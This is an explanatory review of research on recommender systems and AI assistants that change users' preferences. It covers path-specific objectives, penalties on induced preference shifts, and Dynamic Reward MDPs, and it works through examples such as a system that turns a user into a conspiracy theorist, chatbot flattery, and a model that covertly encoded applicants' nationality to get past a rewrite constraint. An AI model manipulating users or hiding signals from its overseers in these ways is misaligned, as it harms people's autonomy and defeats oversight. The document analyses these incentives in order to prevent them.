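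The defence is weaker for recommenders than for political campaigns. Rival campaigns push in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. A recommender that keeps finding what interests a user most can push in one direction for years, even when its objective gives it no reason to. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the content a user finds most interesting might also radicalise that user. Ward and colleagues concede that path-specific objectives do not help with echo chambers and filter bubbles, which are among the harms people most often blame on recommenders.

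*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) shows the same gap in a model of advice. An adviser can gain approval by cultivating a user's reliance, because a reliant user approves more of the same answer. If resets keep the relationship short enough, an optimal adviser never needs to cultivate reliance. But the resets restrict only what an optimal adviser does, and they put no bound on how much control the user loses.

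Some evidence from conversations supports this. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied people who sought everyday advice from language models with hidden incentives. The models' use of manipulative strategies did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. This suggests that the absence of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how much a model changes people's beliefs, though it doesn't show that a model without hidden incentives would change them as much.

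### When the forecast relies on the wrong variable

A path-specific agent can also keep acting as if it had an incentive to change preferences. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents in order to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword comes to overrate that sword and buys it. Suppose the designers make the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. It then predicts that the player will buy the ordinary longsword, which is just as good and cheaper, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

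If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, losing to it changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. These two changes always occur together in the system's data, so the data contains no player who has learned about maces but kept the original ranking. The system may therefore attribute the purchase to the knowledge, which the designers did not mark as delicate. Restoring the original ranking then doesn't change the prediction, and the system continues to promote the mace.

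A member of the team behind *Agent Incentives* replied that the absence of a control incentive had never ruled out side effects, and that the team had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if manipulation were its aim. The mace case supports Armstrong, although the fault lies in the system's causal model. The method would work as intended with a correct model of why players buy, but observational data may not be enough to find that model.

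Another commenter gave a case where the method does work. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and a user leaves after the first post they don't click. Users click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability 0.4, but that click makes them click every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. A recommender that ignores the change of opinion scores the panda posts at only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cat posts.

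### Influence that people would want

The objective ignores good influence as well as bad. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested it in two small games. In the first, a player who is sometimes weak can defend a position to look strong and so avoid an attack. Training without the path from this player's move to the opponent's decision produced an honest player, who retreats when weak. In the second game, one player knows a number and earns reward mainly by helping another to guess it. With the path between them removed, nothing the first player did could affect its reward, so it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got better results in that game with a check that rejects deceptive policies during training but allows honest influence.

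Diana's personal trainer has the same difficulty. If her mood is marked as delicate and the forecast holds it at "tired", every nudge is worth −100, so the trainer will leave her on the couch as long as she rates being left alone above −100. If her mood is not marked as delicate, the trainer has an incentive to change it. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to mark as delicate ethically complicated. Designers who use their method don't have to rank preferences, but they still have to decide which influences a system may use.

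### Later training methods

Recent work has applied the idea of removing incentives to larger learning systems. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) builds on agents that evaluate the future with their current reward function, which Farquhar and colleagues class as holding the delicate state fixed. The method forecasts the consequences of individual learning updates and uses those forecasts to filter the updates. This protects the agent's objective from corruption during training, but a recommender also needs a forecast of its users.

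*MONA*, whose lead authors include Farquhar, applies the approach to language models by rewarding each step without regard to later rewards. In one experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loans. It learned to signal the nationality covertly through its wording under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under *MONA*. The hidden signals returned when approval of each rewrite depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, because the model learned to influence the frozen copy instead of its own later step. This resembles the problem that *Discovering Agents* raised about user models trained on past clicks.

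*MONA* also leaves in place any incentive that takes effect within a single step. A chatbot can earn approval within a single reply by agreeing with a user's beliefs, so *MONA* training does not remove the incentive to flatter.

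## Penalties for preference shifts measured against a baseline

A recommender with a path-specific objective can still change people's preferences by accident. To discourage this, a designer has to measure how far the preferences have moved and subtract a penalty from the system's score. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, proposes doing this before a recommender goes live. The designer predicts how preferences would develop under the new system, compares the prediction with a baseline trajectory that seems safe, and penalizes the difference during training.

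### Predicting preferences from past clicks

In the model, the recommender shows a slate, or list of items, and the user picks one. As before, the value of an item xₜ to a user with preferences uₜ is the dot product uₜ·xₜ, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The user's hidden state includes these preferences and can also include beliefs about what the recommender will show next. After every slate, this state changes in a way that depends on the slate, by a rule the designer does not know.

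The designer does need to know how users choose. In the experiments, the probability that a user picks item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × exp(β u·x)

The number β sets how consistently users pick what they value most. A user with preferences (0.9, 0.2) for politics and sport, choosing between one political and one sporting item, picks the political item about 67% of the time if β is 1 and about 94% if β is 4.

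The preferences inferred from clicks depend on the assumed choice rule. Someone who picks politics two times out of three might have a mild preference and choose consistently, or have a strong preference and choose erratically, and the clicks would look the same. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues reply that earlier simulations made a stronger assumption by specifying the whole law of preference change. They also found that a wrong choice rule predicts clicks less accurately, so designers can compare candidate rules on real data.

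Given the choice rule, a neural network can learn about preferences without observing them. It takes in the slates a user has seen and the choices they made, and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. The choice rule converts that distribution into a probability for each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the item the user chose.

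The designer can forecast a new recommender's effect on preferences before anyone uses it. In each step of a simulation, the designer lets the recommender pick the next slate, draws a simulated click from the predicted probabilities, and adds both to the user's history. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each later step. The forecast can be wrong if the new recommender produces user histories unlike any in the old data.

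The old recommender has already influenced existing users, so one network estimates their original preferences from their later clicks, and another estimates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts.

### The distance from a safe shift

Let vₜ be the preferences that a user would have had at time t if they had changed in a way the designer considers safe. The distance between the induced shift and the safe one is

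D = Σₜ E[uₜ·xₜ − vₜ·xₜ]

where xₜ is the item the user chose under the recommender. For each chosen item, D measures how much more the user values it than they would have if their preferences had followed the safe course.

Suppose the safe course would leave a user with preferences of 0.9 for politics and 0.2 for sport, but the recommender has moved them to 0.3 and 0.8. A sports item is now worth 0.8 to them instead of 0.2, so choosing one adds 0.6 to D. A political item is worth 0.3 instead of 0.9, so choosing one subtracts 0.6. If the user chooses two sports items, D is 1.2. If they choose one of each, D is 0, although their preferences have moved just as far.

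D can therefore be negative, and it ignores changes in how people feel about things they never choose, so it is not a distance in the geometric sense. A recommender that turned someone against classical music without ever offering any would incur no penalty. The formula is better at detecting when a system has made people like what it serves, the kind of shift that raises engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say designers could easily substitute another measure.

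Their training objective subtracts two such distances from engagement, one for each of two safe courses: the user's initial preferences u₀, and the preferences rₜ that they would have had with a recommender that picks at random. Both distances contain uₜ·xₜ, so the terms combine. Apart from an overall scale, the objective becomes

Σₜ E[uₜ·xₜ + a(u₀·xₜ) + b(rₜ·xₜ)]

The experiments set a and b to 1, which amounts to subtracting a third of each distance. The penalized recommender thus scores each item by the sum of three ratings: one under the user's present preferences, one under their initial preferences, and one under the preferences they would have had with the random recommender. It can still gain by changing the user's present preferences if this raises the first rating by more than it lowers the other two combined. A path-specific objective would remove that gain.

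### What each baseline permits and forbids

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline. Under this baseline, every change is suspect, including a teenager losing interest in cartoons, and serving a person's initial tastes is acceptable, even tastes they are trying to lose.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) analyses a similar problem in a simulated population. Each person has an AI assistant that keeps a record of their values. The assistant updates the record at rate λ and pulls the person towards the recorded values with strength α, while the person also learns from changing circumstances. Strong alignment that does not adapt can lock people into values that no longer suit those circumstances.

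If one ignores chance and differences between neighbours, the size of the effect follows from their equations. When circumstances change at a steady rate, a person with an assistant ends up 1 + α/λ times as far behind as a person without one, or four times as far when α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1. If the assistant always refers to initial values, λ is 0 and the gap keeps growing. A recommender that serves old tastes may pull people back less strongly than these assistants do, but its reference point is also fixed.

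The random recommender is meant to avoid this by allowing for "natural" change. Ideally, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ask how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and process all the available content. No one can do this, so they use random slates, which at least remove the recommender's own choices.

Random slates still influence people, and they reflect whatever is in the catalogue. If most videos on a platform are angry, the "natural" user sees mostly angry videos, and the resulting preference shifts are not penalized. Shifts that depend on seeing videos in a particular order are penalized. For example, someone might learn to enjoy chess from videos that build on one another, but would be unlikely to do so from the same videos scattered through a random feed.

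*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India that replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million people with random posts and compared them with 6 million other users. On average, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw in a month by 27%. But it was more harmful for users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts, because they now saw about 13 instead of 10.

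Time spent on the platform fell by 35%, and the most affected users moved to other apps. Those apps' recommenders partly replaced the platform's own, which the random baseline does not account for. Political attitudes did not differ between the two groups, and Kalra's survey was precise enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. A penalty on shifts in those attitudes would therefore have been small during that month. The result is weaker evidence about slower changes, or about how the personalised feed had affected these users before the experiment.

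### Results with simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimated preference against a real person's true one. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is highest when the two directions match and negative when they are more than 90° apart.

Users' preferences start at around 130°. After each slate, users expect to see more of whatever it mostly contained, and they tend to adopt preferences that would make them enjoy such items. They also choose most consistently near 80° and 270°, especially 270°, so a recommender can earn more engagement from users it has moved there. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change people.

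With the random recommender, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement concentrated their preferences near 270° instead. A myopic recommender, trained only for immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree.

The first set of results comes from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with preferences estimated from the true rules by which they change. Each score is the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 runs:

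| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users of the long-term recommender liked what they chose. The same items scored close to zero under the users' initial preferences and below zero under the preferences they would have had if shown random slates. The penalty raised both scores substantially.

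The penalized recommender was trained to maximise this sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked. It does not show that the sum tracks anything that matters to people. The evidence for that is the researchers' own judgement that crowding users into one region looks undesirable.

The penalty also reduced engagement, measured by current preferences, from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that works for improvements of less than one percent would disagree. Some of the lost engagement, however, existed only because the recommender had made its users easier to please. Compared with the unpenalized myopic recommender, the loss is about 8%.

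A real company would not know how its users' preferences change. The researchers therefore also trained recommenders on clicks simulated by the neural network, then scored them both with the true rules and with the network's own estimates:

| Long-term recommender trained on the network | Scored with | Current | Initial | Random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | True rules | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
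| No penalty | Network's estimates | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | True rules | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| With penalty | Network's estimates | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender did almost as well as the one trained directly on the simulated users. The network was less reliable as an audit tool. For the unpenalized recommender, the actual distance from the random baseline (the current score minus the random one) was about 8.2, but the network estimated it at about 5.0. A company relying on the network would have underestimated the shift but still noticed it, because the estimate for the penalized recommender was only about 1.4. The network ranked both penalized recommenders far above both unpenalized ones but put the two penalized recommenders in the wrong order, which suggests it can detect large differences but not small ones.

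The simulation's training data limits how far these results carry over. Half of it came from a recommender that showed the random baseline's slate 80% of the time, so the network was trained on a lot of behaviour close to the baseline it had to predict. Kalra notes that platforms do mix random posts into their feeds, but usually only a small proportion.

The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the opinion of a user who always clicks settles at a weighted average of their original opinion and the recommended one. Someone who starts at −1, sees articles at +1 and gives their original opinion a weight of a quarter ends up at 0.5. A user who gradually cuts back on the platform returns to −1. Simulations in which users can't disengage may therefore exaggerate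 how far a recommender can move people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that forced choice is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing.

### Later uses of learned user models

Later research has developed the learned user model more than the penalty. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model to predict user engagement and uses the predictions as rewards for a recommender. To check that the model responds to preferences, the researchers took users who strongly liked a category and changed their 5-star ratings in it to 1-star. The predicted engagement with a fixed item changed to match the edited history. They call the model a useful proxy for reward but "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

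*ProRL* (2026) uses a simulator to shift preferences on purpose. The platform picks an item the user has never engaged with, and the recommender learns a sequence of intermediate items that draws the user towards it. To lead a science-fiction fan to a comedy, it might recommend *WALL-E* and then *Zootopia*. Accurate predictions of preference change are as useful for causing shifts as for avoiding them, so better simulators will protect users only if companies also choose to penalize shifts.

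*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) instead penalizes harm and lets preferences move. In its experiments with films, a recommender that accounted for how users change did better than the alternatives for the great majority of users. Its performance fell when users were more resistant to change, which suggests that it worked partly by changing them. A penalty on shifts would discourage a recommender from leading people away from harmful material. Penalizing harm allows this, but someone must first decide what is harmful.

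### Changes that people would welcome

Natural preference shifts are not always good, since people left to themselves can become lonelier or more prejudiced. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues claim only that natural shifts are relatively safe. They assume that designers don't know which shifts are good but can list a few that they somewhat trust. The method then flags large departures from those shifts for investigation. The researchers accept that it will penalize some harmless recommenders.

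That defence is reasonable for an audit, where a person can review a flagged recommender and approve it, but weaker for training, where the recommender learns to avoid every shift that isn't on the list, including the ones people want. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools cultivate self-regulation and tolerance, and that public-health campaigns try to change preferences about smoking.

Recommenders can cause welcome changes too. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. A random feed would probably have contained fewer such series, so a penalty measured against that baseline could have counted against recommendations that helped her understand herself.

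Ashton and Franklin (2022) give a simpler case in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Suppose a mushroom recipe is worth −0.5 to this person at the start, and would still be worth −0.5 after a random feed. A recommender that gradually introduces mushrooms raises the value to 0.6. The penalized objective then scores the recipe at 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5, or −0.4, so the recommender learns to avoid a dish that the person wanted to like and now likes. The score would be the same for someone who never wanted their tastes to change.

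A designer could reduce the penalty or add such changes to the list of safe shifts, but would first have to know which changes people welcome. Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences, people's preferences about their own preferences, can settle this. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A person might be glad to become a vegetarian after reading about farming, but resent becoming one because an app had quietly stopped showing recipes with meat.

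Ashton and Franklin find the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift promising, but call its execution "lacking". They would have a recommender predict how an item might change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. The recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. Asking for consent would still require predicting how content changes preferences, which the predictive model in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' method could do. Ashton and Franklin's objection therefore applies much more to the method's baselines than to its predictive model.

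Asking people about their meta-preferences seems hard to avoid, because these are hard to infer from clicks. In Brown's example, a user who stops on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, thought it a waste of time or been talking to their spouse. Other behaviour is more informative. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them to the end. But a recommender can learn from such choices only if the platform offers them.

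In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues list evaluation by natural shifts as one of eight possible objectives. They acknowledge a similar gap in Dynamic Reward MDPs. The reward functions in these models rate actions and outcomes, so they can only indirectly represent a preference about being influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a reward function also rate the transition from one reward function to another.

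Meta-preferences can also change, so a recommender that needs a user's consent could gain by changing what the user will consent to. Ashton and Franklin concede this, though they consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness can change that wish. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

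## Dynamic Reward MDPs: when the reward function itself can change

A person whose meta-preferences have changed may welcome what they once objected to. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) can describe such a person. It lets a designer see where the person's earlier and later evaluations disagree, and when an AI system gains by moving the person from one to the other.

### The formal model

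A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states of the outside world and A the set of actions, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of preference states. For every θ in Θ there is a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which rates the step from s to s′ by action a as a person in that preference state would rate it. The transition function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next preference state together. One action can therefore change the world, the person or both. A policy can depend on s, on θ and on the number of steps left, so the system is assumed to know what the person currently wants.

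Carroll and colleagues illustrate these joint dynamics with a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a robot and a human make soup for 25 points a dish. The human also gets θ bonus points for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each plate of soup they deliver, with θ between 0 and 1. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each delivery halves θ, so doing a job makes the human like it more. Since a soup takes three onions and one plate, a human who loves onions can collect two more bonus points per soup than one who loves plates. If the robot maximises the human's reward as the human feels it at each moment, it has an incentive to block the plates until the human switches to onions.

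Designers can write down R_θ for a game, but for a real person, Carroll and colleagues define it as the output of the best available reward-learning method applied to that person in state θ. Better methods might distinguish preferences from hunger or mistaken beliefs, so some apparent changes in reward would disappear, but they doubt that all of them would. Finding a single "true" reward function behind the changing ones would require either a perfect model of human bias or a person in a perfectly unbiased state of mind, and they expect to have neither.

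### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob is not a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The outside world has only one state, so nothing changes except Bob. The rewards are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
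| By Bob's original view | 10 | −100 |
| By his changed view | −100 | 100 |

Each of Bob's views covers every step, including steps when he holds the other view. The original Bob wants no conspiracy content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Bob as a conspiracy theorist wants it even if he stops being one.

Suppose the system scores each step by the view Bob holds when it acts, and adds up the scores. Showing the content costs 100 the first time and earns 100 every time after that, so over H steps the total is

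−100 + 100(H − 1)

Doing nothing earns 10H over H steps. Over two steps, the content earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the content earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and the content's lead grows by 90 with each further step. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Applying either of Bob's views to all three steps gives a different picture:

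| Policy over three steps | Original view throughout | Changed view throughout | View held at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show the content | −300 | 300 | 100 |

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises

E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

where θ stays the same throughout the sum, whatever the person's actual preferences are at each step. The best policy by Bob's original view is never to show the content, and the best by his changed view is always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. An ordinary MDP has only one θ, so it can't be ambiguous in this sense.

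A system can earn more reward by influencing a person even when all of that person's possible selves would rather it didn't. In another example from the same paper, the original self rates doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer that the system do nothing, but the changed self rates everything higher, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings given at each step will influence the person at every step except the last. Over three steps this earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45, compared with 15 for doing nothing.

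That system gains because it counts a point from one self the same as a point from the other, and Bob's case depends on this too. Dividing all the conspiracy theorist's ratings by 100 doesn't change what he wants, and the model is still normatively ambiguous. But each later showing now earns 1, less than the 10 for doing nothing, so the system leaves Bob alone at every horizon. The system's incentive to change Bob therefore depends on comparing the two selves' ratings on a common scale, while the normative ambiguity does not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons.

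A defender of the running total might say that the original Bob simply hasn't objected strongly enough, but a stronger objection to the first showing only means that the system must plan further ahead before it changes him. If he rates that showing at −10,000, the system still changes him once it plans 113 steps ahead. To be safe at every horizon, his objection has to grow with the horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in reply, and the two could keep outdoing each other forever. This is a good answer if the two Bobs are choosing numbers in order to win. It is weaker if the original −100 left out how much he would mind spending years as a conspiracy theorist, because then he is correcting a bad measurement.

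These are also the rewards in Diana's story, with a nudge from her AI trainer in place of the conspiracy content, so no general rule can give priority to both the original Bob's preferences and the energised Diana's. A designer could write a separate rule for each story, but a system that picks posts for millions of people affects their hobbies, travel plans and politics, and nobody can write a rule for every case. Even the verdict on Diana is open to doubt, because she may have good reason to want to be left on the couch, and Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging her could be paternalistic.

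### What counts as influence

To say that a system influenced Bob, one has to know how he would have turned out otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, which always takes a do-nothing action. Under this policy, some sequences of preference states are more likely than others, and the resulting probability distribution is the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person's reward function if

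P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the reward function in this sense. For Bob and the running total, the incentive appears at a horizon of three steps. If even one optimal policy leaves the reward function's natural evolution unchanged, there is no incentive by this definition, although a system might still learn an optimal policy that changes it.

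Influence is judged against how preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, and they may have changed on their own. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook, so that return is his natural evolution. A system that keeps showing him conspiracy content then counts as influencing him, even though his preferences never change.

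An agent can have an influence incentive without having what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, which one can look for in a causal influence diagram. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent rewarded only for acting unpredictably. Its best policy is to act at random, and random actions might happen to change what people want. The agent has no instrumental control incentive over preferences because they don't affect its reward, but it does have an influence incentive because its best policy changes them anyway. Carroll and colleagues chose a definition that includes such side effects partly because of Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, in which users' interests drifted even after the direct incentive was gone.

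They call their definition the broader one, but it also misses cases that the diagrams identify. Over two steps, the system's best policy is to leave Bob alone, so it has no influence incentive. Suppose its first action stays the same, but Bob has the view he would have had after seeing conspiracy content. The second step is then worth −100 if the system does nothing and 100 if it shows the content, instead of 10. The total depends on Bob's preferences, and the system's actions can change them, so the system has an instrumental control incentive even though it does best by leaving those preferences unchanged.

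A diagram can show whether a person's preferences are a means to the system's reward without using any numbers. The DR-MDP test shows whether the best policy would change those preferences, but it requires the rewards, the transition probabilities and the horizon.

### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers had disagreed about planning horizons. Krueger and colleagues favoured keeping systems myopic, while others had found influence incentives at a horizon of one step or had suggested longer horizons to reduce them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

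A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a difficult idea takes N steps, a system trained over fewer than N steps can't carry it out during training. A longer horizon can also make the benefits of influence outweigh its drawbacks, as it does for Bob. But it can also account for later drawbacks, which may make the influence not worthwhile.

A single kind of influence can show all three effects. In an example from the paper's appendix, the system has two available plans. One does nothing and earns 1 per step. The other spends two steps changing the person, at a cost of 10 each, and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 a step. The change in the person doesn't take hold within a single step, so influence is impossible at a horizon of 1. After that, the totals are:

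| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one at every other horizon where it is possible. A designer who tested this system only at 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence.

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which influence wins at every sufficiently long horizon. It covers finite models with two preference states, an original and a changed one. The person starts in the original state, and nothing happens by chance. The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state that it can reach, and the change is permanent. Let r̄ be the real-time reward per step, averaged over an endless run. The condition is

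r̄(after the change) − max r̄(without the change) > ε

for some ε above 0. The left-hand term is what some policy earns once the person has changed, and the maximum covers all policies that never change the person. If the condition holds, then beyond some horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

The proof builds a policy that outperforms every policy that leaves the person alone. It takes the shortest route to the critical state, changes the person, and then follows the policy with the high average reward. Reaching that state takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is bounded. The new policy eventually gains more than ε per step over any policy that leaves the person alone, so over a long enough horizon it makes up the loss. There are finitely many policies whose actions don't depend on the time step, so a single horizon is long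 enough to outperform all of those that leave the person alone. Allowing time-dependent policies doesn't change the result, because any long path in a finite deterministic environment consists of loops and a short remainder, so good timing can add only a bounded amount of reward.

The theorem does not quite cover Bob's model, because doing nothing reverses his change. The argument still works for him, since a system that always shows the content never lets him revert. The averages differ by 100 − 10, or 90 per step. The first showing puts the system 110 behind, and it makes up the loss in two more steps.

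Carroll and colleagues describe the conditions as weak, which is true of the limit on the initial loss of reward. The requirement that influence earn a higher average reward than leaving the person alone is more demanding. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarised users click more often, so a recommender can meet this requirement by polarising them. In Sparr's, extreme users click no more than moderates, so changing them brings no such gain. If the averages are exactly equal, whether influence is optimal may keep changing as the horizon grows. The appendix to Carroll and colleagues' paper has a case in which influence earns 1 every step, while leaving the person alone earns a small amount and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is optimal at odd horizons and suboptimal at even ones, however long they get.

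The theorem also uses undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor γ and no fixed end, showing Bob conspiracy content increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above 0.55. Below that, later rewards count too little to make up for the first loss, however long the system runs. So a designer could weaken this kind of incentive by shortening the horizon or discounting more steeply, and both make the system more short-sighted.

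### Clickbait and the limits of short horizons

Short-sighted systems also have influence incentives. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a recommender can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers rewards from then on. A recommender that considers only the next step shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it, whereas one that plans at least two steps ahead and replans after each step shows news.

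A designer can't remove this incentive by shortening the horizon, because it exists even when the horizon is one step. Lengthening the horizon helps here, and Carroll and colleagues cite a 2019 talk in which Chen said that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender that plans further ahead might also learn to addict its users, which takes many steps. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical and say it is unclear whether real recommenders find such harmful strategies.

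The best policy also depends on how an episode ends. If the recommender stops collecting reward at a fixed time, its best policy is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because the user's disillusionment arrives too late to affect its reward. A recommender that always plans a few steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it never switches to clickbait. A company that trains its recommender on separate sessions, and doesn't reward it when users return, creates a last step in every session.

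It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each candidate video and shows the video with the highest prediction. It compares videos one at a time and does no explicit planning. But the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on the sessions that the latest policy produced. Each retraining estimates how well the current policy does over a whole session, and choosing videos with the new predictions improves on that policy. Policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, alternates the same two steps. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy that a long-term planner would choose.

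In practice, prediction errors, changing audiences and the filters that add variety to a feed interfere with this convergence, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has studied by how much. An auditor can still treat the longest period covered by the measures such a recommender optimises as its effective horizon, whatever the company calls its algorithm. For example, a recommender that picks one video at a time by its predicted effect on next month's visits has a horizon of a month.

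### What the model takes as given

All these results assume that the designer knows the person's possible reward functions and how actions change them. Carroll and colleagues outline how a designer might learn both. The designer would group many people by preference state, learn a reward function for each group, and estimate the transitions from records of people over time. This works if different people pass through the same preference states and respond to the system in the same way, and the records cover enough situations. It also requires observing each person's preference state, which the earlier method for recommenders had to infer from clicks.

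Records of people's preferences over time are also scarce. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that applied alignment work often relies on static snapshots of preferences, whereas data that follow people over time can reveal whether and how their preferences change. Even with such data, someone who approves of a decision in March and rejects it in June may have changed their mind or may have answered carelessly one of the two times. A method that treats every inconsistency as a new θ will therefore mistake noise for influence.

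Asking about a preference can also change it. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate but not when told its mortality rate, although both figures describe the same outcomes. They conclude that eliciting a preference partly creates it. In DR-MDP terms, asking a question is an action that can change θ, so a designer who surveys people to learn how θ changes may also influence it.

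Carroll and colleagues reply that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, since the hard choices remain even for a designer who knows everything. This is right about normative ambiguity, because better data about Bob would not settle which version of him to serve. The reply is weaker for Theorem 1, whose condition compares the actual averages before and after a change. Nobody can tell whether a given recommender meets that condition without knowing the dynamics.

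The do-nothing action is a further idealisation. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks posts by upvotes to show news by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were a feed full of clickbait, with the same users and recommenders, the natural evolution would be towards disillusionment. The short-sighted recommender would then have no influence incentive, and the one that shows news would have one.

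Removing a system altogether gives a clearer baseline, but not a neutral one. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The ordinary feed therefore influences people compared with having no Facebook, but it might influence them less, or in another direction, compared with a simpler feed. Kanwal and Tran regard influence as unavoidable and think designers should govern it instead of trying to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues keep the inaction policy as a theoretical tool and advise extra caution where inaction is hard to define.

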